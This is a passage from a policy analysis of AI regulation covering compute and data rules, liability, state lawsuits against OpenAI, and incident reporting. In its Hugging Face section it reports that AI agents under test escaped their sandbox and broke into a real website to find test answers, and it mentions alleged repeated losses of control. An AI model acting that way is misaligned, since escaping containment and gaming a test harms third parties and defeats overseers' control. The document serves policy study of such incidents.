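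Demirer and colleagues inferred these cost increases from how firms changed their mix of data and computing, assuming that European and American technology would otherwise have developed in the same way. They excluded multinational companies, fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer, and any effect on innovation. Firms in countries with stricter regulators seemed to cut their data more, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Studies of the law's wider effects have had mixed results. Jia and colleagues found that investment in European technology ventures fell, while Zhuo and colleagues found no short-run effect on the connections between internet networks.

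AI developers have more ways to replace data with computing than these firms did. They can train a model on the same text several times, as O'Brien and colleagues did after filtering out dangerous biology. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but further passes soon added little. Developers can also pay for computing to generate synthetic text. A training-data control that removes a tenth of a developer's text may therefore leave its training compute unchanged or increase it. A control would probably have to be much stricter to slow capability as a compute cap does.

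A compute cap is also a poor substitute for a rule on data. A developer with less compute can train a smaller model or use fewer tokens. If it uses fewer tokens, it will probably drop the worst web pages first and keep the books. The cap could therefore make training cheaper and slower without helping authors.

### When a compute subsidy helps consumers

Governments can also try to protect competition by paying for compute. Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year in computing subsidies to firms that provide services based on large models, and several other Chinese cities have similar schemes. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses game theory to examine when such a subsidy benefits consumers.

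Their model has one company that provides a foundation model and two competing firms that adapt it, for example into assistants for lawyers. Each firm pays to clean its own specialist data and uploads it to the provider. The provider pays for the computing needed to fine-tune the model and charges the firm a fee based on the amount of data. The firm then pays a second fee whenever its customers use the fine-tuned model. More fine-tuning makes a better product, so quality depends on spending by both the provider and the firm.

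Qian and colleagues find that a compute subsidy helps consumers only when the costs of computing and data preparation are low. They also find that consumers gain when compute becomes cheaper for other reasons. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a subsidy helps only if consumers gain more from it than the government spends.

An example much simpler than their model shows how that can happen. Let c be the cost of computing and d the cost of preparing data. A firm pays (c + d) × q² / 2 to reach quality q, so each improvement costs more than the last, and it earns 12 for each unit of quality. It therefore chooses q = 12 / (c + d). Consumers gain q², because a better product is worth more to each user and also attracts more users. The government then pays 1 unit of c, and the provider passes on the full saving.

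| Computing cost | Data cost | Quality before and after | Gain to consumers | Cost of subsidy | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 → 6 | 20 | 18 | +2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 → 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 → 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | −1.1 |

When both costs are low, the subsidy covers a third of the total cost and the firm does much more fine-tuning. If either cost is high, the same subsidy covers only a sixth, and quality barely improves. About 70% of the subsidy then pays for fine-tuning the firm would have bought anyway, compared with 44% in the first row. In the last row, computing is already cheap, but the firm can't afford to prepare enough data to use more of it.

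Rules that encourage price competition, such as a duty to show the full price clearly, lower prices but leave firms with less to gain from improving their products. They help consumers when fine-tuning is expensive, because firms then do little of it and there is not much quality to lose. When fine-tuning is cheap, the lost quality can outweigh the lower price. Rules that encourage competition on quality, such as a ban on exaggerated claims about what an AI product can do, always help consumers in the model. They also raise the provider's profit and reduce the two firms' profits, so the firms can be expected to oppose them.

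The right policy changes as chips improve, because cheaper compute can make a previously wasteful subsidy worthwhile and a price rule useless. Training-data controls can make a worthwhile subsidy wasteful, because licences, filtering and record-keeping make data more expensive to prepare. A government that tightens its data rules while subsidising chips could therefore cancel much of the subsidy's effect.

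The model leaves out several things that matter for regulation. It has only one provider, so a firm cannot threaten to switch to another or fine-tune an open-weight model on its own chips. The number of firms is fixed at two, so the model cannot show a subsidy bringing in a new firm or a costly rule driving one out. Consumer surplus excludes harm to other people, such as an author whose book ends up in the training data or the victim of a cyberattack.

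### Competition among foundation models

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal and each extra use costs very little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. Chips, data and skilled staff are also scarce, and early leaders gain from experience. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where many open models already existed.

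They wanted competition authorities to stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the products built on its models, and thought the leading developers might need to be regulated like public utilities, on price, quality and access. They also saw an advantage in concentration, since a company without close rivals has less reason to release a model before it is safe.

Vipra and Korinek's prediction for the market behind the frontier has held up better than the fear of a single winner. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete at the frontier, and open-weight models are some months behind them. The frontier group is still small, which Vipra and Korinek had allowed for, because most other developers can't afford the largest training runs. But a frontier developer now has only a short time to earn back its costs before customers can get similar ability elsewhere.

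Open weights lower prices because any cloud company can run the same model. By the approximations used earlier, generating a million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour would do this in about six minutes, for about 20 cents. Real services cost more because they usually run chips less efficiently when generating text. But no host can charge far above its costs for long if others offer the same model.

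Customers may keep using expensive models even when cheaper ones are available. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models. In 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet processed about 80% of the text. Some buyers may have needed the extra ability, while others may have trusted a familiar name or not looked for alternatives. Larger companies have switched to open models for some tasks. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer service because they were good, fast and cheap.

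Regulators should check what a rule does to open-weight developers, even those with a small market share, because these developers limit what everyone else can charge. A licence fee per work could especially hurt a developer that gives its weights away, since the model earns it little revenue to cover the fee. A compute threshold is less of a problem for developers some way behind the frontier, because they can usually reach the same ability later with less compute.

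### Three kinds of lost innovation

People who warn that a rule will harm innovation may mean that companies will launch fewer products, that research will slow down, or that researchers will work on different problems. A rule can cause one of these without the others, and each prediction needs different evidence.

The Play Store study measures the loss of products. Its argument about luck suggests that such a loss is most serious where many small developers try ideas whose success nobody can predict. A content rule with no minimum company size, such as California's AB 2013, applies to these developers, although its duties are fairly light. Large training runs are more predictable because developers can forecast a model's prediction error from smaller runs, though particular abilities are harder to foresee. A high compute threshold is therefore less likely to prevent an unexpected success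 by an unknown firm.

A rule can slow research and still lead to more products. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company whose research compute is capped shifts chips from research to serving customers, so the number of new apps might rise while progress on the underlying models slows. Delaying a product also does less harm than preventing it. If a medical tool would be worth $100 million a year to patients for ten years, a rule that delays it by a year costs them about $100 million, while a rule that prevents it costs them $1 billion. Delay is more harmful when the tool saves lives, because patients who die in the meantime cannot benefit later.

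Regulation can change the direction of innovation, which may be a loss or a gain. The number of privacy-compliance vendors per website more than doubled in the seven months after the GDPR took effect, though from a very low base. Apps also became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend. In AI, a training-data control gives developers a reason to work on filters and synthetic text, and a limit on pretraining loss encourages reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears could be less safe. Access controls encourage efficient training, which helps students and small firms but also reduces the compute needed for dangerous abilities. A successful chip control can therefore make a compute threshold go out of date sooner.

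A government has to start measuring before a rule takes effect if it wants to find out later which of these effects the rule had. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the GDPR, and Janßen and colleagues could not find a group of apps unaffected by the law. A legislature could avoid both problems by recording new models, prices and research spending for a year beforehand, then applying the rule to some randomly chosen firms six months earlier than to others of the same size.

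## Assigning responsibility for harm

When an AI system hurts someone, the user and several companies in the supply chain may have contributed. Content rules and compute rules place duties on different parties, and they differ in whether the government must wait for an injury before acting.

### One death traced through the chain

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chat assistant on a frontier model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The assistant tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and the customer takes both and dies. The table compares an output control on dangerous medical advice with a compute rule like California's SB 53.

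| Party | Part in the death | Under the output control | Under the compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Sold the developer an archive of health forums containing the error | No duty, unless the law also has a training-data control | No duty |
| Model developer | Trained the model | Liable if the rule covers whoever generates the advice | Must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks |
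| Cloud provider | Rented out the chips | No duty | No duty, though an access control might require identity checks |
| Pharmacy | Offered the assistant to patients | Liable | No duty |
| App store | Distributed the assistant | Usually no duty until someone reports the problem | No duty |
| Customer | Relied on the advice | His family may get less if he ignored a clear warning | No duty |

Under output controls, assigning responsibility starts with a wrongful output and a victim. If a man dies after a pharmacy's AI system gives him medical advice, his family has a transcript, and a court can decide whether the advice was wrong and whether it killed him. Dividing the blame is harder, because the pharmacy will blame the model and the developer will cite terms of use that forbid medical advice. Violations of training-data controls can also have identifiable victims, such as the authors in the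 Bartz settlement.

The compute rule identifies the developer and its duties before anything goes wrong, but none of those duties concerns drug interactions. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Publishing a safety framework would not have saved the customer, though California could fine the developer up to $1 million if it had also failed to publish one.

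A family suing over a death would get little help from a breach of a compute rule. In an American negligence suit, breaking a statute counts heavily against a defendant only if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the type of harm that occurred, and the family would still have to prove that the breach caused the death. A compute rule lets the state act before a catastrophe, but it does little to compensate the victims of ordinary accidents.

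### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

One principle of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, places liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend this principle as a starting point, but they use the example of an AI giving wrong medical advice to show how much people can disagree about which party that is. The developer could have trained a more cautious model, the deploying firm could have added warnings, the platform could have filtered the advice, and the user could have checked it.

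Whether the developer or the firms using a model should be responsible for harm can depend on how many firms use it. Suppose each firm's medical assistant makes one serious error a year. A firm can spend $50,000 a year checking answers against a drug database, which prevents 90% of its errors. The developer can spend $5 million a year on better training, which prevents 60% of the errors at every firm.

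| Firms using the model | Cost per error prevented by the developer | Cost per error prevented by the firms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $833,000 | $56,000 |
| 1,000 | $8,300 | $56,000 |

The duty belongs on the firms if there are ten of them, and on the developer first if there are a thousand. In the second case, 400 errors a year would remain, and the firms' checks could prevent 360 of them for $50 million, or about $139,000 each. That is worth paying if the errors kill people. A drafter who looks for a single cheapest party may therefore miss precautions worth taking at two points in the chain.

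Curl and Rozenshtein would hold developers and deploying firms mainly responsible for unpredictable failures, such as invented facts. They suggest focusing on the user in cases of deliberate misuse. They think joint and several liability may be appropriate for material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images. This lets a victim collect full damages from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others, so every company in the chain has a reason to take care.

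Contracts can undo a statute's allocation of liability. A large developer may require its customers to cover any damages it has to pay, and a small firm that needs the model will probably sign. If the legislature wants the developer to bear the cost because only the developer can fix the model, the statute should void such clauses.

### When to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors in choosing between safety regulation and liability. Regulation sets precautions in advance, while liability makes the injurer pay for harm afterwards. Liability works better when the people running an activity know more about its risks than a regulator does. Regulation works better when the injurer could not pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth factor is administrative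 cost, which usually favours liability because courts deal only with cases in which harm occurs.

| Condition | Sexual deepfake | Mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The maker knows what the image shows and that the subject never agreed | The developer knows its model best, though a regulator can compare several companies |
| Can the injurer pay? | A teenager usually cannot, but a large platform can | Probably not, since the harm could exceed everything the developer owns |
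| Is a suit likely? | The victim knows about the harm but may be unable to find the maker or afford a lawyer | Many victims would sue, but it may be hard to prove how much the model contributed |
| What does it cost to administer? | A removal request costs far less than a lawsuit | There are few developers to supervise, but each inspection is expensive |

In both cases the injurer has better information than the regulator, which on its own would favour liability. The other conditions matter more for the mass-casualty attack. A company gains from a precaution only what it saves in expected damages:

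saving = chance that victims sue and win × reduction in the probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose an attack would cause $1 trillion in harm, the developer has $100 billion in assets, and better security would lower the yearly probability of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. The security would be worth $1 billion a year to society. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so if victims have an 80% chance of winning in court, the security would reduce its expected liability by only $80 million a year. Liability alone would therefore give the developer no reason to spend $200 million a year on security.

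Insurance would normally fill part of this gap, because insurers demand precautions from their customers. But Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If so, requiring insurance by law would help with moderate accidents but not the largest ones.

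Liability fails in the deepfake case for a different reason, which is that few victims sue successfully. Suppose users of an image app make 100 sexual deepfakes a year, each causing $50,000 in harm, and a $200,000 filter would stop nearly all of them. The filter would prevent nearly $5 million in harm, but if only one victim in 100 wins a lawsuit, it would save the app's owner only about $50,000, so the owner doesn't buy it. A court could correct this by awarding 100 times the harm in each successful case, provided the owner could pay $5 million. Multiplying damages would not help with the mass-casualty attack, because the harm already exceeds what the developer can pay.

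Higher awards may also deter less than the formula implies. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so spending money on detecting violations may work better than raising penalties.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. A developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. The proposal would fit the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which did limited damage but revealed a much larger danger. However, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which is far too little if the averted disaster was a thousand times worse.

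Shavell concluded that combining regulation and liability is usually best, and that a company should not escape liability just because it met the regulatory minimum. For a deepfake, a removal duty limits the spread and a claim for damages compensates the victim. For a mass-casualty attack, the law has to rely mainly on duties that apply beforehand. A clause that protects a developer from lawsuits once it has filed its safety framework is risky, because the developer may know of precautions that no regulator thought to require.

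### Penalties and what the enforcer has to prove

The laws in the table differ more in their maximum penalties than in their duties.

| Law | Who enforces it | What they have to prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | European Commission | The provider broke a duty, or refused information or access, intentionally or negligently | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
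| California SB 53 | Attorney general | A large frontier developer failed to publish or report something, made a false statement, or broke its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | A large frontier developer broke a similar duty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Federal Trade Commission | A platform failed to remove an image in time after a valid request | About $53,000 per violation |
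| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | $2,500 per violation by each defendant |

For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $900 million. SB 53's maximum for one violation would equal less than 20 minutes of revenue and would not pay for one large evaluation team. The SB 53 fine may still matter, because a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could alarm customers and investors.

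SB 53 is fairly easy to enforce once the state knows the facts, because the state can compare what a company did with what it published. However, the company writes its own framework, and vague commitments are harder to break than precise ones. SB 53 also sets duties for smaller companies that train a model above the compute threshold, but it penalises only large frontier developers.

Illinois will be the first state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can find a breach that no accident or whistleblower would reveal. Drafters should specify whether the auditor must check that a company followed its framework or judge whether the framework was good enough. The auditor should also be liable for careless work, as financial auditors can be.

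None of the compute rules in the table provides compensation for victims. The Take It Down Act doesn't help a person depicted in a sexual deepfake get damages either. It provides for criminal prosecution and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, not the private right of action that Curl and Rozenshtein describe. California lets the person depicted sue the deepfake's maker, and a 2025 amendment extended liability to companies that knowingly keep supplying services to deepfake pornography sites.

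A new EU directive on product liability makes private claims easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. An injured person can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The presumption would help the pharmacy customer's family, who could hardly explain how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters produced its answer.

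### The states' suits over ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Their main charge, however, is that the company told the public without basis that its products were safe, especially for children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

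Most of the claims rest on consumer protection laws. Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, lists Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, the Kansas Consumer Protection Act and three Nebraska statutes, including one on designing online services for children. These laws generally let a state win penalties by proving that a business deceived consumers, without having to prove that the deception caused a particular death.

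Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, includes product liability and negligence claims as well as deceptive practices claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. A negligence claim usually requires proof that carelessness caused an injury, which is hard after a suicide because the person may have had many troubles before using the chatbot. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will make this argument and also claim First Amendment protection for ChatGPT's output.

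A free-speech defence is less likely to defeat the deception claims, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The law on chatbot output is much less settled. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. The parties later settled, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

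The states are following a method that has already worked against Meta. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. The method also deals with Shavell's concern that victims may not sue. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said state law lets her act for every Iowan harmed.

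A weakness of the deception theory is that a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its compute on safety research. A rival that never made such a pledge could not have broken it. Mandatory disclosure, such as SB 53's published frameworks, partly fixes this by requiring every covered developer to make some commitments.

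OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its conduct during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, with safeguards removed and too little monitoring, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also calls the agents' July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that the company misled the public about its precautions.

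Suing a company over its conduct avoids the problem of proving intent, which autonomous agents make harder in other areas of law. The main federal anti-hacking statute requires intentional access to a computer, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended this attack. California has to show that the company ran its tests in an unlawful or unfair way, made misleading statements, or created a public nuisance. It does not have to find a person who chose the target.

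A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a community shares, and courts usually order the defendant to remove it. California courts have applied the doctrine broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it overturned a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer and warned against using the doctrine to regulate products. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company did not interfere with a right shared by the public, and California would probably answer that the same testing endangers any computer on the internet.

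Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the allegation is true, it supports Shavell's point about who holds the information and is a good reason to give regulators access to a developer's records before they need a subpoena.

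The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents and held both OpenAI defendants responsible for each, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order on how it tests models could matter more than the penalty.

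OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company adds that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps are relevant to what a court should order now, but they do not answer the allegation that the safeguards were inadequate in July.

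The table sorts the claims by what they depend on.

| Claim | Mainly depends on | Must someone have suffered harm? | Does company size or compute matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception about ChatGPT's safety (eight states and Florida) | The company's statements, with harmful outputs as evidence that they were false | Usually not, for penalties | No |
| Product liability and negligence (Florida) | How the company designed the product and how careful it was | Yes | No |
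| Unfair competition (California) | How the company ran its tests and what it said about them | Not for penalties | No |
| Public nuisance (California) | How the company ran its tests | The public must face a substantial interference with a shared right | No |
| A violation of SB 53, for comparison | Whether the developer met its disclosure and safety-framework duties | No | Yes, both |

Iowa's suit belongs in two rows, because it includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

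Private groups have a harder time suing over a danger that has not yet hurt them, because since 2004 California has required private plaintiffs under the same Unfair Competition Law, but not the attorney general, to show that they lost money or property. The state's highest court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter an unlawful practice. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the law in November, asking for court orders to stop the alleged violations, and the 2023 decision may allow them to proceed.

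Some of the eight states' demands resemble a compute rule more than a consumer remedy. One, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), would restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, which no laboratory or regulator has settled. The order would also bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could still build the same models. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is strongest against this demand, because a limit on a line of research makes little sense unless it covers every developer able to pursue it.

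## Preparing for incidents

A lawsuit over an AI incident can take years, but the response has to start within hours or days. A drafter should therefore decide in advance who must detect a problem, report it, contain the harm, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. The table shows what each kind of rule can contribute.

| Step | What a content rule can provide | What a compute rule can provide |
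|---|---|---|
| Detect | A way for victims and users to flag output they can see | Monitoring by the developer, and regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally |
| Report | A removal request to the platform | An incident report to the government |
| Contain | Removal of copies, filters on the model, or a block on the service | A halt to a training or test run, or to a customer's use of chips |
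| Repair | A search for remaining copies | Access to the developer's records, to find out what went wrong |
| Prevent | New tests of the filters before a feature returns | Proof of better security before a run restarts |

Existing compute rules provide only part of what the right-hand column lists. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require risk summaries and incident reports, but neither lets an official halt a training run.

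### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to edit any posted picture with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users began asking Grok to undress the people in the photographs, and the results appeared publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

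| Date | What happened | Days since December 29 |
|---|---|---|
| December 29 | Use of the editing feature surges | 0 |
| January 2 | India gives X 72 hours to report on its response. French ministers refer the images to prosecutors | 4 |
| January 5 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, demands an explanation by January 9 | 7 |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | 10 |
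| January 9 | X limits Grok's image tool on the network to paying users | 11 |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | 12–13 |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
| January 14 | California opens an investigation. X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes | 16 |
| January 26 | The Commission opens a formal investigation | 28 |

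The main restriction came 12 days after India's order and 9 days after Ofcom's first contact. Filters for this kind of request already existed, so most of the delay was probably the company's choice. When Reuters reporters tested Grok soon after the restriction, it still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests.

The US duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours did not begin until May 2026, and it would have worked poorly in this incident. At 3 million images in 11 days, X would have had to handle about 273,000 a day if victims had reported them all. At two minutes each, that is about 9,100 hours of work a day, or more than 1,100 moderators on eight-hour shifts. Many of the images would also have fallen outside the Take It Down Act, because Grok often put people in bikinis or underwear and the Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct. When one company both generates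 and publishes the images, requiring it to filter the generator prevents far more harm than requiring it to remove images one at a time.

A compute threshold would have changed almost nothing. xAI trains very large models, but the harm came from a new feature with weak filters, and adding a feature uses no training compute. SB 53 took effect on January 1, during the incident, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover sexual images. China's requirement to repeat the safety assessment after any important update would have suited this case better, because a change to the service triggers it.

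### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the site to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure their full ability.

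The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is the source for the June alert.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission. An internal team notices such access in late May |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call let the evaluation continue |
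| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, and then rebuilds the service |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access through the rebuilt service |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it down |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
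| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it starts stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report |

OpenAI began stopping the runs 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI says the people handling the July 5 incident did not know what the internal team had seen in May. It accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

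The victim, Hugging Face, detected the attack before the company whose agents carried it out did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack material. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

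An output control would therefore have done little to prevent this incident and could have slowed the response. A ban on producing attack code for the public would not have applied to an internal test. A ban that covered internal tests would have stopped OpenAI from measuring how dangerous its models were, unless it exempted such testing, in which case these runs would have been exempt too. A legislature that requires filters against hacking should also require developers to set up a way for verified security teams to bypass them before an attack happens.

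A compute rule could have covered the test, but the one in force, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report what happened. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

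Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably fails this last condition, since it hurt nobody and did limited damage. It is also unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every means they could find. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading seems better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The state reached the same result as KQED. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

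New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition and had not taken effect. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that these duties apply once a model is on the market, and the research model that carried out most of the break-in never was. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that the AI Act may cover models a company uses only internally. The duty might also apply through GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model that took part in the break-in, if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by then.

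### Reporting deadlines

Deadlines differ in what starts the clock as well as in length.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Normal deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | The platform receives a valid request | 48 hours to remove the image | None |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours to report to the state | 24 hours to tell a suitable authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
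| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days to report to the state | 24 hours, as in RAISE |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

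The AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay". The specific EU deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to show compliance.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the best-drafted trigger for incident reporting. Under SB 53, a company could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers have decided whether the event qualifies. RAISE avoids much of this delay by also starting the reporting period when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Neither act specifies whose knowledge counts, which would have been a problem at OpenAI, where one team had seen what another team needed to know. A drafter could count the knowledge of any employee responsible for security or safety.

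In the Hugging Face break-in, requiring reports of near misses would have mattered far more than shortening the deadline. If all these rules had applied and the reporting period had started on July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, a report would have been due on July 23 under RAISE, July 25 under the EU's five-day limit and August 4 under SB 53. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, before any of these deadlines. If a law had also required a report of the unauthorised internet access on May 26, the deadlines for that report would have been May 29, May 31 and June 10, all at least a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.

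Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover near misses. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures, including events involving unreleased models. They note that a company often can't tell whether a model deceived it until after an investigation, so they think the law shouldn't wait for proof of deception before requiring a report. A duty this broad would produce more reports of minor events, and they suggest limiting the work with a short initial notice, a fuller account once the company has the problem under control, and periodic summaries for less urgent cases.

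A better trigger is not enough if the report contains little. Reports under SB 53 and RAISE must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short plain statement describing it. Reports under the EU code also cover the chain of events, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A short statement in late May that an agent had reached the internet might have meant little to a state office without the power to ask questions and the staff to understand the answers.

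Under the state laws, anyone who may be affected also gets little warning. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The public gets only anonymised totals in annual reports, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had attacked it. A drafter could require a developer to notify victims as soon as it knows who they are, allowing a delay only if the notice would help an attacker.

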